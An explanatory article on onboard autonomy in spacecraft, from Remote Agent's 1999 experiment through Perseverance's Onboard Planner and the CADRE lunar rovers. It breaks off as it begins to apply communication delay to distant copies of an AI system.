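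A different method had already found the same kind of error in 1997. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, used a model checker, a program that works through every order in which threads can take their turns. They spent about 12 person-weeks building a simplified model of one part of the executive and one week checking it. They found five errors, one of which had exactly the same form as the error that later caused the deadlock but was in another part of the code. Checking more of the code might have prevented the failure, but each model took so much work to build that the team relied mainly on ordinary tests.

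The craft was in no danger, so the team left the engine running while they investigated. They sent low-level commands through the executive, which could still respond to them, and collected information about its state before stopping the experiment on Tuesday afternoon. Rayman (1999), the mission's chief engineer, reported in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that the engine then shut down on a back-up command Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine.

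### A new test overnight

By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the error in the code and written a small patch. Remote Agent had already met about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives. The team spent about ten hours overnight designing and testing a six-hour session to cover the rest.

On Wednesday the mission's managers approved the new session but refused to send the patch. The deadlock had needed very unlucky timing, and they judged it unlikely to happen again within six hours. Nobody had tested the patch enough to be confident that it wouldn't cause another problem. The team prepared a procedure for meeting most of the remaining objectives if the deadlock came back.

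Goal-based commanding helped the team prepare quickly because they didn't have to write and check every command. Nayak told JPL that the ground team would otherwise have needed days to make a new plan. But writing the goals took expertise. Bernard and colleagues call it a "black art" that only one or two team members had mastered.

The new session ran on Friday, 21 May, with three more simulated faults. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that had stopped communicating, correctly traced a fault to a sensor rather than to the device the sensor was measuring, and switched to a different set of thrusters when one appeared stuck shut. It also made one plan while carrying out another.

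Another unplanned problem arose when a message about the engine's start-up was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent, leaving Remote Agent with an incorrect record of the engine's state. The designers had known that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages but had decided that a solution was beyond the scope of the experiment. The error was harmless, and Remote Agent met all its remaining objectives. When Bernard and colleagues wrote their report in 2000, no one had found out why the message was lost.

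### Choosing what to photograph

NASA's next long-running system of this kind, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, started in 2003 on the Earth Observing-1 satellite. It worked in Earth orbit, where mistakes were easier to correct. Autonomy was useful even with little light delay, because the satellite could collect more pictures than it could send to the ground, and a volcano might stop erupting before people had seen the first picture and asked for another.

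The software combined image analysis with a planner and an executive, according to Chien, Mandl and colleagues (2005). It searched each new picture from the satellite for features scientists had specified, such as the heat of an eruption. If it found one, the planner could schedule another look. If the picture showed mostly cloud, the software could delete it to make room for a better one, as Rabideau (2004) explains.

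In 2004 the satellite photographed Mount Erebus, an Antarctic volcano. The software detected heat from the summit lava lake and arranged for more pictures without waiting for instructions, SpaceNews reported. In January 2017, another satellite's detection prompted the system to observe the Ethiopian volcano Erta Ale. By the time volcanologists asked for pictures of the eruption, the satellite had already sent them, according to SpaceRef's *How AI Captured a Volcano's Changing Lava Lake*.

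The system guided the satellite for more than 12 years, so onboard planning lasted well beyond the Remote Agent experiment. But its new decisions were mostly about which pictures to take or keep. A wrong choice would usually mean losing a picture, and the ground team could change the software's instructions without a long wait.

### Choosing which rock to hit

On Mars, NASA delegated an even smaller decision. Curiosity's ChemCam instrument fires a laser at a rock and identifies chemical elements from the light the vaporised material gives off. The laser has to hit a feature that may be only centimetres wide. Before 2016, while the ground team waited for pictures after a drive, the rover either left the instrument idle or fired it at a preset angle and measured whatever was there.

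AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) runs on the rover and chooses the target. JPL first tried it in 2010 to aim a camera on Opportunity, and Curiosity has routinely used it to aim its laser since May 2016. It looks for rock outlines in a navigation camera image by joining up edges, places where the brightness changes sharply. It measures properties of each rock such as size, shape, brightness and distance, discards targets that would be unsafe or out of range, and ranks the rest against a profile that scientists have set. A full run takes 2.5 to 7.5 minutes.

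For Curiosity's 13-metre drive on 14 July 2016, scientists had set the rover's AEGIS software to favour bright bedrock over the darker rocks, which tended to lie loose. After the drive, AEGIS selected a suitable rock and the laser hit nine points on it, all within half an hour of the navigation picture, according to JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars*.

*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017), a paper led by JPL's Raymond Francis, reports that over 2.5 km of driving through new terrain, AEGIS selected the material the scientists most wanted more than 93 per cent of the time. Untargeted pointing was expected to hit that material about 24 per cent of the time. The 24 per cent is an estimate of what the laser would have hit without AEGIS, not the result of a side-by-side trial, but the gap is too large for a modest error in the estimate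 to explain. The gap persisted over the first four years, when, according to JPL, AEGIS selected preferred targets more than 86 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for untargeted pointing.

These figures measure how well AEGIS followed the scientists' criteria, not whether the criteria were good or whether a scientist looking at the same picture would have noticed something more interesting. AEGIS has still contributed to discoveries. It picked the target with the highest concentration of chlorine that ChemCam had measured until then, and this finding led the scientists to plan further observations.

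AEGIS can also correct the aim when people have chosen the target. The rover's pointing is typically uncertain by about 2 milliradians, or 6 millimetres at three metres, which is enough to miss a thin mineral vein. The software takes a close-up, finds the vein and re-aims the instrument, usually in about a minute and a half.

After AEGIS came into use, ChemCam's average rate rose 22 per cent, from 255 to 311 laser shots a sol. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance, which began using it in 2022. During one 83-sol campaign, Perseverance's team included AEGIS in 45 of 48 plans. JPL says no AEGIS command has ever triggered Perseverance's safety protections. If AEGIS picks an uninteresting rock, the rover loses a little time and power, and scientists can choose a better one the next sol.

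### Did Remote Agent prove its case?

Remote Agent's developers had good reason to say it proved that goal-based control works. On a real spacecraft, it made workable plans from goals, recovered from several faults and replaced a plan that could no longer work. The deadlock was caused by a programming error that can occur in any multithreaded software, not by poor planning. Conventional software has had worse failures, such as the one that led to the loss of Schiaparelli.

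The claim that Remote Agent met 100 per cent of its objectives is weaker evidence than it seems, though. The objectives were to demonstrate abilities, such as making a plan on board or replanning after a failure, and one success was enough for each, so they did not measure how often Remote Agent would succeed. It ran twice, and an unplanned software problem occurred both times. It diagnosed simulated faults that the team had chosen and rehearsed, but people on Earth had to work out what caused the deadlock.

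Even before the deadlock, missions had reasons to hesitate about giving spacecraft goals instead of commands. In 1997 Deep Space 1's managers rebuilt their flight software around a version from an earlier Mars mission, and reduced Remote Agent from part of the core software to an experiment lasting at most six days. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes how the design changed once the developers began working with ground operators. The prototype had aimed for full autonomy, but the operators needed to be able to change the goals, correct the software's information about the craft and send detailed commands themselves. Being able to send detailed commands later helped the team diagnose the deadlock.

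The planner worried the spacecraft team more than any other part of Remote Agent, although it performed well in flight. Its behaviour was hard to predict, and the team had struggled to retest it after late changes. The experiment showed that onboard planning was possible, but the planner's behaviour was still hard to check. Remote Agent had cost $8 million to develop, and Bernard and colleagues still listed better tools for checking its models among the main needs of future missions.

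The experiment supports both views, because whether software can run a spacecraft is a separate question from whether a mission should rely on it. Nayak and colleagues believed the experiment had made NASA mission teams more willing to use highly autonomous systems. The mission's managers did let Remote Agent run again three days after it had stalled, but only for a short session, with an off switch, on a craft that could safely wait. On Mars, NASA let onboard software control individual drives and laser shots long before it let software manage a rover's routine schedule. Perseverance's Onboard Planner took over that job in October 2023, more than 24 years after the Remote Agent experiment.

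## How does Perseverance rewrite its own schedule on Mars?

Since 5 October 2023, the Onboard Planner has scheduled most of Perseverance's sols. The ground team still chooses what the rover will do. The planner sets when each activity starts, when the heaters switch on and when the rover sleeps, and it revises these times during the sol. JPL calls the whole system, including the tools on Earth, Simple Planner.

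The planner has a narrower job than Remote Agent had. It receives its list of tasks from Earth and fits them into the time and energy available, rather than working out which tasks would achieve a goal.

### What the team sends

In place of a master sequence, the ground team now sends a plan file of up to 100 activities. As Parjan and Gaines (2024), in *In OBP We Trust*, explain, the file gives the conditions under which each activity may run but leaves the exact time open. The entry for one activity might look like this (the values are invented):

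| What the team specifies | Entry for photographing a drill hole |
|---|---|
| Priority | Second, after the drilling |
| Allowed start | Between 11:00 and 15:00 |
| Expected duration | 40 minutes |
| Dependency | The drilling has finished |
| Resources | Mast cameras, power, data storage |
| Heating | The mast motors must be warm |
| Type | Mandatory |

An activity can be optional, in which case the planner runs it only if there is time and energy to spare. The file also sets limits for the whole plan, such as the lowest charge the battery may reach and the charge it must hold when the next plan starts.

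Dependencies keep activities in a sensible order when their times change, so that pictures of the rover's new surroundings, for example, still come after the drive. By choosing the form of a dependency, the ground team can also decide beforehand whether dropping one activity should mean dropping those that depend on it. In one test, engineers set up four activities, A to D, each depending on the one before it, and let B run so long that C no longer fitted in the schedule. The planner dropped D as well when D required C to have finished, but D went ahead when it required only that C had finished or was not on the schedule.

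### How the planner fills a sol

The planner places activities one at a time, in order of priority. It starts with the range of times the team allows for an activity and removes every start time that would break a dependency, exceed the power limit or clash with something already on the schedule. It then adds the activity only if the necessary heating and sleep would fit around the times that remain. Gaines and colleagues stress that the planner does not move or delete an activity after placing it, although it can choose a different time when it next builds a schedule.

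Sleep matters because of the battery. Over a period t, the battery's energy changes by

(power generated − power used) × t

Perseverance's battery loses charge whenever the rover is awake, even if it is doing nothing else, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025). So the planner has to fit naps between activities to let the battery recharge.

*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes heating as by far the most complicated part of the software. Motors need longer to warm up early in the day, so moving an activity also changes how much heating it needs. To keep the calculation manageable, the planner divides the sol into intervals of 10 or 15 minutes and assumes a constant temperature within each one. It can let two neighbouring activities share one warm-up if they use the same equipment. Some heaters can run while the rover's computer is asleep, but at certain times it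 is too cold for the heaters to warm the equipment enough.

A separate program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule. It checks the rover's state about once a second. It can start the next activity early if the rover is idle and the activity is ready, or delay an activity that isn't ready at its scheduled time. These small changes don't need a new schedule, but if a delay grows too long, the controller drops that start time and the planner looks for another.

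Reich and Chien (2025) report in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that the planner builds a new schedule when a new plan begins, when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails or the controller stops it, and when an activity ends much earlier or later than expected. It also builds one every hour while the rover is awake. On Mars, the planner has built between 5 and 55 schedules a sol, averaging about 16.

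Building a schedule takes time, so an activity's start time could pass before the planner finishes. To prevent this, the planner does not schedule any new activity to begin within a short period after it starts calculating. Engineers call this period the commit window.

### A drill that finishes early

This example sol is invented, but it follows the planner's rules. The rover has to drill into a rock and photograph the hole. Scientists have also requested an optional 20-minute movie of dust devils. Running the drill and the mast heaters together would exceed the power limit, so the heating has to wait until the drilling is over.

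If the rover uses 60 watts more awake than asleep, and the mast heaters use another 30 watts, then the movie uses an extra 90 watts for 20 minutes, or 30 watt-hours.

| | Schedule at 10:00 | Schedule at 11:35 | What the rover does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 10:00–12:00 | Finished | 10:00–11:35 |
| Heat the mast | 12:00–12:40 | 11:35–12:15 | 11:35–12:05 |
| Photograph the hole | 12:40–13:20 | 12:15–12:55 | 12:05–12:45 |
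| Optional movie | Left out | Left out | 12:45–13:05 |
| Start of nap | 13:20 | 12:55 | 13:05 |
| Energy above the battery limit | 3 Wh | 28 Wh | 13 Wh |

At 10:00 the planner calculates that the rover will have only 3 watt-hours to spare, so it leaves out the movie. The drill then finishes 25 minutes early, which triggers a new schedule. The rover can now sleep 25 minutes sooner, which saves 25 watt-hours and brings the spare energy to 28 watt-hours, still just short of what the movie needs.

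The mast is warmer than predicted and needs 30 minutes of heating instead of 40. The plan controller starts the photographs ten minutes early, without waiting for a new schedule. This saves 10 watt-hours that the rover would have used to stay awake and 5 that it would have used for heating, leaving 43 watt-hours to spare. When the photographs also end ten minutes early, the planner builds another schedule and adds the movie, which needs no separate warm-up because the mast is already warm.

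A master sequence would have started the heating only at noon, and it could not have added the movie. The example leaves out the few seconds the planner takes to produce each schedule and the energy saved by running the drill for less time.

If the drill had run late instead, the controller would have delayed the heating and the photographs. If the drill had still been running at its cut-off time, the controller would have stopped it and run its clean-up commands. The rover could still have taken the photographs, because they required only that the drilling had ended, whether or not it had succeeded.

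### Why the search is so simple

Because the planner never revises its choices, it sometimes misses a better schedule. Suppose activity A takes an hour and can start at any time from 10:00 to 12:00. Activity B also takes an hour but has to start by 10:30. If A has the higher priority and the planner puts it at 10:00, B no longer fits. A planner that could revise its choices would move A to 11:00 and run both.

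JPL accepted this weakness mainly because Perseverance's main computer is slow. It runs at 133 megahertz and divides its time among about 90 programs. Reich and Chien estimate that a modern phone has 50 times as much computing power. The engineers wanted a new schedule in less than 30 seconds, or 60 at most. This would be hard to guarantee with a planner that could revisit its choices, because even 15 activities have more than 1.3 trillion possible orders. A good search can skip most of them, but its designers can't easily predict how long the worst case will take.

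Remote Agent's planner did revisit its choices, and it took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a schedule. On Perseverance, it would still have taken about 8 to 14 minutes if its speed had risen in line with the processor's. The Onboard Planner averaged six seconds per schedule in its first year, according to Gaines, or about a minute and a half of computing per sol, though the comparison is loose because Remote Agent was solving a broader problem. A slow planner would also delay driving, because planning takes precedence over AutoNav when both need the processor.

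Engineers could also prove that the simple algorithm always finishes, by showing that each part takes a limited number of steps for a plan of a given size. An earlier version might not have met this condition, because it searched numerically for the time to start heating. The engineers replaced that search with a table, which gives an answer in a fixed time. Their proof covers only the scheduling algorithm, so the plan controller could still have a timing error like the one that stopped Remote Agent's executive.

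Simpler software is also easier to test. The engineers studied a way to predict how long each schedule would take to build, which would have let the planner adjust the commit window and waste less time. They decided the benefit didn't justify the extra code and testing, so the commit window has a fixed length.

People on Earth can compensate for some of what the planner misses. The ground scheduler uses the same core algorithm as the onboard one, according to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), so the team can roughly predict what the rover will do. If the team sees that the planner will drop B, it can raise B's priority or prevent A from starting before 11:00. It can't do this for every way a sol could unfold, because it doesn't know in advance which activities will run early or late.

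### What the planner may not do

The planner can't invent a scientific goal, add an activity that is missing from the plan file, or run one outside the times the team allows. It also can't change what an activity involves, because each activity runs command sequences from Earth, which the planner can only start and stop. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) reports that JPL assured the mission's scientists that they would keep control of what their activities contained and when they could happen.

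Sapphire Canyon, one of the mission's best-known results, is a sample that Perseverance drilled in 2024 from a rock that may preserve signs of ancient microbial life. Chien includes it among the discoveries made while the planner was in control, and the rover did drill it during a three-sol plan that the planner ran. But the planner only scheduled the work and had no part in judging that the rock was worth sampling.

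The planner also can't change the contact windows, so it has to schedule around them. Its sleep requests go through the same checks as commands from Earth, so that the rover isn't asleep when it should be communicating. Fault protection guards against the planner's mistakes as well as human ones, and engineers added monitors for the battery's charge and for errors in the plan.

Sometimes the hardware requires tighter limits on the planner. Switching the sample-handling arm's heater on or off puts extra load on the arm, which could damage it or trigger fault protection. The team therefore has to keep the rover awake through several activities in a row, even if the planner could save energy by letting it sleep between them.

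JPL has also left some of the planner's abilities switched off. One would let it choose between more and less demanding versions of an activity, and another would let an activity continue until time or energy ran out. In 2022, Gaines and colleagues still expected to use both. By 2025, according to Waldram, the mission had decided that they were not useful enough to justify testing them and preparing the team.

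Within these limits, the planner still makes choices that affect the science. If there isn't enough energy for every activity, it chooses which one to leave out, and nobody on Earth can object until the time for that activity has passed. The team makes this choice in advance through the priorities it sets.

### Seven years before the first full plan

JPL began developing Simple Planner in 2016, but the main test campaign didn't start until October 2021, eight months after Perseverance landed. The late start let testers take plans the rover had already carried out, convert them for the new software, and use real temperatures and battery readings in their simulations. Because they had this record, they dropped a planned set of randomised tests, which Reich and Chien say would have been critical if the planner had gone into use at landing.

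The testers couldn't try every possible sol, so they separately tested the planner's abilities, such as handling dependencies or waking the rover, and also tested it on complete, realistic sols. Most tests ran on a simulator that was at least six times faster than real time and contained the rover's actual flight software.

Parjan and Gaines count 57 problems that the team found and resolved before the first release. Several of the most serious involved heating. The engineers resolved some problems by adding a flight rule that told the ground team how to avoid them, instead of changing the code. A flight rule takes less work than a software fix, but it leaves the flaw in place and works only if people follow it.

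The team then tried the planner on Mars three times between May and July 2023. The first trial lasted about half an hour and used dummy activities, which moved none of the rover's mechanisms. The planner had to start activities early and late, stop one that ran too long, and end the plan. The second trial also used dummy activities but added contact windows, sleep and heating. In the third, the planner ran the rover for an entire sol of real science and engineering work.

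The ground team also had to learn a new way of working. More than 150 people took a seven-session course with over ten hours of material. From 2 to 14 August 2023, the team rehearsed the whole process with a nearly identical rover on Earth while running the real one. On 25 August, the team began writing its plans as constraints instead of fixed times, which gave it six weeks of practice before the Onboard Planner took over. For about the first six months, a specialist in the planner's behaviour joined the planning shifts and examined the results.

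The team also had to make sure the planner could handle every kind of routine rover work. Otherwise, people would have had to switch between two systems indefinitely, which would have required more training and increased the risk of sending the wrong commands.

When the planner entered regular use on 5 October 2023, it had less freedom than it has now. Activities could start early or late and take more or less time than expected, but they stayed in the order the team had chosen. The rover could save energy for later sols but could not use it for extra work the same sol. A second release, which the team had expected to introduce in spring 2024, let the planner reorder activities within set limits and add optional ones. By then the planner had obeyed its constraints and saved energy under the first release, and Waldram credits this experience with establishing the operators' trust.

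### The record since October 2023

The first two columns of figures come from JPL talks in 2025. The December totals come from *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for October 2026.

| | To 29 January 2025 | To 25 September 2025 | To December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | Over 400 |
| Sols | 429 | 656 | Over 700 |
| Schedules built | 6,917 | 10,688 | Not given |
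| Activities requested by the team and run | 7,810 | 11,864 | Over 12,000 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | Over 20 km |
| Rock cores | 4 | 8 | More than 10 |

The team used the planner on roughly 93 per cent of the about 702 sols between its first day of regular use and 25 September 2025. They returned to the master sequence from 8 November to 1 December 2023, during solar conjunction. Chien mentions no other return in the 2025 talk, but Waldram also lists one for a flight software update. Both report that no fault in the planner had forced the team back to the master sequence.

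These totals show that the planner is reliable enough for daily use, but they don't measure how much it adds, because the rover would also have driven and drilled under a master sequence. All the figures, including those for the planner's benefits, come from the JPL teams that built or operate it, and they had no second rover on the same terrain for comparison.

Perseverance can drive farther when it starts earlier, because a drive often has to end by a certain time of day. The rover averages about 93 metres an hour when it steers around obstacles by itself, according to Maimone and colleagues, so starting half an hour early adds about 46 metres. This fits Gaines's report that the planner has typically added tens of metres to a drive, with up to 75 metres in one case and nearly 800 metres in total during the first year. On the way to its parking place for the 2023 conjunction, the rover drove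 70 metres farther than predicted, which freed a sol for other work.

More accurate heating has improved some measurements. SHERLOC, an instrument on the rover's arm that looks for organic chemicals, works best in a narrow temperature range. Under the master sequence, cautious predictions often led to too much heating. If the instrument is already warm, the planner can start the heating later or the measurement earlier. But because the range is so narrow, SHERLOC doesn't tolerate flexible heating well, according to Waldram, so the team has to manage the instrument carefully.

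Optional activities are the clearest measure of extra work. In what Chien calls an informal analysis of more than 300 sols up to September 2025, 96 per cent of these activities ran successfully. They added about 7.7 per cent to the activities the team had planned directly, or roughly one extra activity for every 13. Many were observations of the atmosphere. The rover recorded one dust-devil movie two hours earlier than planned, at a time that suited the scientists better.

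The 7.7 per cent figure is based on the number of activities, so a short weather observation counts as much as a long measurement of a rock. The 96 per cent figure reflects the team's caution as well as the planner's skill. If nearly every optional activity fits, the predictions made on Earth are probably still too pessimistic, and the team could have planned some of this work as mandatory.

Gaines reports that flaws in the planner's software contributed to two lost activities in the first year. The planner failed to schedule one, and the other was lost when the rover rejected a plan file after an unusual start through a relay orbiter. Waldram also includes the heating tables and ground tools, and counts six incidents of failed activities by March 2025, more than half of them caused by heating. Over that period, Simple Planner accounted for 25 of the mission's 159 incident reports, and the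 team caught most of those 25 problems on the ground.

The planner has also saved energy that the rover couldn't use because its battery was already full. Parjan and Gaines found that the first release lost about 20 per cent of its savings this way. To avoid overcharging, the planner sometimes keeps the computer awake to use up power. The team has tried to waste less by improving its power predictions, adding more optional activities and letting the battery run lower. Saving energy will matter more as the rover ages, because its nuclear generator produces less power every year.

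## How do several machines coordinate without waiting for Earth?

Perseverance's Onboard Planner schedules a single rover, and nearly every other deep-space mission also uses one craft run by one team. Even when two machines have worked side by side on Mars, people on Earth have coordinated them. They planned the flights of Ingenuity, the small helicopter that landed with Perseverance, and the rover only relayed the commands. Evidence about groups of machines that coordinate themselves comes mostly from Earth orbit and from three Moon rovers that had not flown by December 2026.

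The rovers belong to CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration), which JPL's *CADRE Mission Overview* calls the first demonstration of its kind. The Moon is too close for light delay to be the main reason for the project. Kanjumba (2026), in *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*, argues instead that an operation people must constantly supervise from Earth will not easily grow into an industry. CADRE therefore tests coordination, and any lesson for more distant groups has to allow for the longer delay.

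### A shared picture in orbit

NASA has tested one method in Earth orbit by running its Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy (DSA) software on Starling, a group of four small satellites launched in 2023. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the satellites exchanged information until each had the same information about the whole group. In this approach, each satellite plans the observations for all of them and then carries out its own part. No satellite has to be in charge, because they should all produce the same plan from the same information.

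DSA treats planning as an integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem with whole-number choices. In a simple version, x_ij is 1 if satellite i observes target j and 0 if it doesn't, and v_ij is the value of that observation. The software maximises

Σ v_ij x_ij

while giving each satellite at most one target and each target at most one satellite. Suppose the values are as follows (the numbers are invented):

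| | Target P | Target Q |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Satellite 2 | 3 | 4 |

The best plan sends satellite 1 to P and satellite 2 to Q, for a total of 9. If satellite 1 then loses its good view of P, that observation is worth only 1, and the best plan is to swap targets, for a total of 7. But if satellite 2 doesn't get the news, it keeps to the old plan while satellite 1 follows the new one. Both then observe Q and neither observes P, for a total of 4. Even the old plan would have been worth 5 if both had followed it.

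Radio links between satellites in low Earth orbit are fairly predictable, so the satellites' information about the group will usually match. On the Moon, rocks can block the signal between two rovers, and the dust the rovers kick up may also affect it. Rabideau and colleagues feared that lost messages would cause confusion that was hard to diagnose, so they gave CADRE a leader instead.

### How CADRE picks a leader

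CADRE consists of three suitcase-sized rovers and a base station on the lander. The base station relays messages to and from Earth and helps with computing. All four carry the planning software, but only the leader's copy is active.

Every ten seconds, the members run an algorithm that links them in a network without loops and picks one as the appointer. The appointer then chooses the member furthest from its temperature and power limits as leader. Engineers call this process leader election. The current leader keeps the job unless conditions change a lot, so two similar rovers don't swap roles every ten seconds. In *Lunar Leader*, Albee, Bhamidipati and colleagues (2024) extended the basic algorithm to handle members that drop out, return or become less suitable, and demonstrated it with CADRE's flight software.

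A second member is the "designated survivor" and keeps a copy of the leader's information. Every ten seconds, each member sends the leader and this backup only the facts that the leader needs for planning and can't work out for itself. The copies may briefly differ, which the engineers accepted because a group that stopped work until every copy matched could get stuck whenever a radio link failed.

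If the leader fails, the other rovers choose a new one. Each rover drops any of the old leader's tasks that it hasn't started, runs the necessary clean-up commands, waits for its running tasks to finish, and then reports that it is ready. The new leader assigns no work until every participating member has reported. This prevents two leaders from directing the group at once. Rabideau and colleagues say that losing a leader causes at most ten seconds of idle time before planning restarts. That figure probably describes the election better than the whole handover, which has to wait for the slowest running task.

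The group would lose planning information only if the leader and the backup both failed before the others could replace them. This is unlikely if failures are independent, but heat affects every rover at once. Around lunar noon, a rover can drive for only a few minutes before its processor exceeds the 65 °C limit.

### Dividing the work

In CADRE's first experiment, the rovers map an area whose boundary the ground team sends. The leader divides the unexplored part into pieces, one for each rover. Each rover repeatedly drives to a frontier, the edge between ground it knows is passable and ground it hasn't seen. The rovers send their maps to the leader, which combines them and redraws the pieces as the unknown area shrinks. If one rover can't drive, the others carry on.

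The second experiment needs closer cooperation. The rovers drive in formation and study the ground below with radar, with echoes passing between them, so the distances between them have to stay within limits. The leader plans a route for the whole group and gives each rover a corridor and a schedule for moving through it. As long as every rover keeps to its corridor and schedule, the spacing is right and the rovers don't have to negotiate each movement. If one can't keep to its corridor, the others have to stop while the leader plans a new route.

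The leader schedules tasks much as Perseverance's Onboard Planner does, but its information may be out of date, so software on each rover checks the rover's own battery and temperature and can delay a task or declare it failed. For example, if the leader schedules a drive because its data shows a full battery, but the battery is actually empty, the rover won't drive.

A rover can't check the other rovers in the same way, because it doesn't have their data. Suppose rover A stops during a formation drive. It tells the leader, which tells B and C to stop. If the message is late, B and C keep driving after the formation has broken. Rabideau and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suspect that no design can fully avoid it.

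A related limit applies to links that can lose any message, and it follows from a well-known result in computer science called the coordinated attack problem. Suppose some fixed exchange of messages could guarantee that two rovers either both start driving or both stay put. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender must do the same thing either way. To match, the receiver must also do the same thing whether or not it gets the message, so the last message is unnecessary. The same reasoning removes the message before it, and so on until none are left. Rovers that exchange no messages can't respond to each other, so no such guarantee is possible. Engineers can only make failures rarer. For example, CADRE's stop message contains only a task number, to give it the best chance of getting through a bad link.

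People on Earth still choose the area to map, the destination and shape of a formation drive, and the rovers that take part. The leader doesn't start a formation drive until every participating rover is ready, so a rover that failed permanently could hold up the others until someone on Earth removed it from the list of participants.

### Tests on Earth and a late launch

The engineers first tested CADRE's planning in simulations, making tasks start late, run late, end early or fail. This exposed several errors in how the team had defined the tasks. The engineers then drove development rovers outdoors at JPL, by day and night, among rocks and craters. The rovers explored areas from 6 by 6 metres to 22 by 13 metres and drove in formation towards goals 6 to 20 metres away. When one rover couldn't follow its corridor, the whole group stopped as intended. The group also kept going when its leader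 changed.

The rovers that will go to the Moon had to stay in a clean room. In the longest tests, they stood still while their software cycled between waking and sleeping for more than nine hours. The software responded correctly to sudden drops in battery charge, temperature spikes and team members that entered safe mode. Only these tests included all four members, because the development hardware had three.

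CADRE's software therefore works in the situations its developers tried, but Rabideau and colleagues don't give a failure rate, and no test combined four members, outdoor driving and lunar conditions. The team's main reason for choosing a leader was how radio behaves on the Moon's surface, which is hard to reproduce on Earth.

CADRE has no flight results yet. Rabideau and colleagues expected it to fly in 2025 or 2026 aboard IM-3, a lander from Intuitive Machines, but NASA's *Moon Base* now lists IM-3 for early 2027. According to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026), the company is timing the mission around its first lunar satellite, and its chief executive said the launch is planned for March or April. The rovers must then survive the landing, and both of the company's earlier landers tipped over. If the rovers survive, JPL plans to run the experiments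 during one period of lunar daylight, about 14 Earth days.

### Messages that have to wait

CADRE's design relies on every member always having some link to the leader, even a slow one. Spacecraft that are farther apart often have no such link, because a planet blocks the signal or no contact is scheduled. Delay-tolerant networking lets them send data without a continuous path. To prevent data from being lost, each node stores a message until the next link opens, then passes it on. For example, a rover on Mars might send a map to an orbiter at 10:00. If the orbiter's link to Earth opens at 13:00 and the signal takes 20 minutes, the map arrives at 13:20, when it is three hours and 20 minutes old. In general, a message's age on arrival is the sum of its waiting, transmission and travel times over every step.

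A late command, like a late map, can mislead a rover. When a delayed task arrives, a CADRE rover rechecks whether the task is still feasible, then carries it out if it is and reports a failure if it isn't. This protects the rover but doesn't show whether the sender would still want the task done.

### Three rovers on Mars

Suppose three rovers like CADRE's are each mapping part of a region on Mars, 20 light-minutes from Earth. Rover A finds a trench that cuts it off from half its area, but rover B could reach the other side. A local leader could redraw the areas, or the rovers could wait for Earth to do it. The table uses CADRE's ten-second update interval and five-second window for handing over tasks. Its other inputs are assumptions that the leader needs 30 seconds to make a new plan, that people on Earth need ten minutes, and that the link to Earth is always open.

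| Event | With a local leader | With Earth assigning the work |
|---|---|---|
| Rover A reports the trench | 0 | 0 |
| The leader or Earth has the report | 10 s | 20 min |
| The new areas are ready | 40 s | 30 min |
| Rover B has its new area | 45 s | 50 min |
| Earth knows about the trench | About 20 min | 20 min |
| Earth's first instruction about it arrives | About 50 min | 50 min |

The local leader can get B working more than 60 times faster than controllers on Earth can. Six such changes in a row would take the leader under five minutes and controllers on Earth five hours. With the usual single planning cycle per sol, the controllers would need about six sols.

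During mapping, B and C can continue in their own areas while they wait. A formation drive is harder to run from Earth. If A stopped, word would take at least 40 minutes to reach B and C, even if a computer on Earth replied at once. The team would have to send all three rovers a timed plan with generous margins, much like a master sequence, and one unexpected rock could still spoil the measurements.

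The local leader can respond quickly because the other robots are close. A radio signal takes about 0.13 microseconds to travel 20 metres and back, so almost all of the 45 seconds comes from CADRE's update interval and computing. But a leader on Mars would be little help to a craft at Saturn, which would wait hours for its answer, as it does for Earth's.

De Curtò and colleagues modelled a student design for a compact group of 100 tiny spacecraft near Jupiter that take turns on one radio channel. Each transmits for 18 milliseconds in every two-second round. With an assumed round trip to Earth of 5,190 seconds, the group could complete almost 2,600 rounds before an answer arrived.

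Taking turns limits each craft to less than 1 per cent of the channel's time. The modelled group collected 32 per cent less data than its target. The paper's condition for reaching the target is that the share of time each craft is active, multiplied by the share of craft that work, is at least 0.73. The design reaches only 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50. Even if every craft worked, the product would be only 0.55, which contradicts the paper's suggestion that cutting failures below 2 per cent would be enough by itself.

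The last two rows of the three-rover table are the same in both columns. If the scientists on Earth think the trench is the best thing in the region and want all three rovers to study it, their instruction arrives after about 50 minutes in either case. With a local leader, B has by then spent 49 minutes mapping the far side, perhaps driving away from the trench. The team could have sent a rule in advance that trenches take priority over mapping, but only if someone had anticipated finding one. A faster leader can also make more decisions before the scientists can object to the first. At 45 seconds per decision, the group could change its plan 66 times before their first reply arrived.

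## When would delay force distant AI copies to decide alone?

The three rovers in the last example could change their plan 66 times before Earth's first reply reached Mars. Copies of an AI system could be in the same position. An AI copy is one running instance of a system that also runs elsewhere, and its coordinating centre is the place or system that sets the copies' aims and sends them instructions. Copies far enough from the centre might have to act independently, as spacecraft do. How far is far enough depends on how fast the copies make decisions and what they lose by waiting.

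### Delay and thinking speed

Suppose an AI agent takes ten seconds over each step of its work, where a step might be reading a file or sending a command to a machine. On Mars, with a 40-minute round trip to Earth, it could take 240 steps before the centre's answer arrived. On the Moon, the answer would arrive during the first step. At Voyager 1's distance, the agent could take 17,280 steps. In general, if each step takes a time t, the number of steps before an answer is

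k = 2d/(ct)

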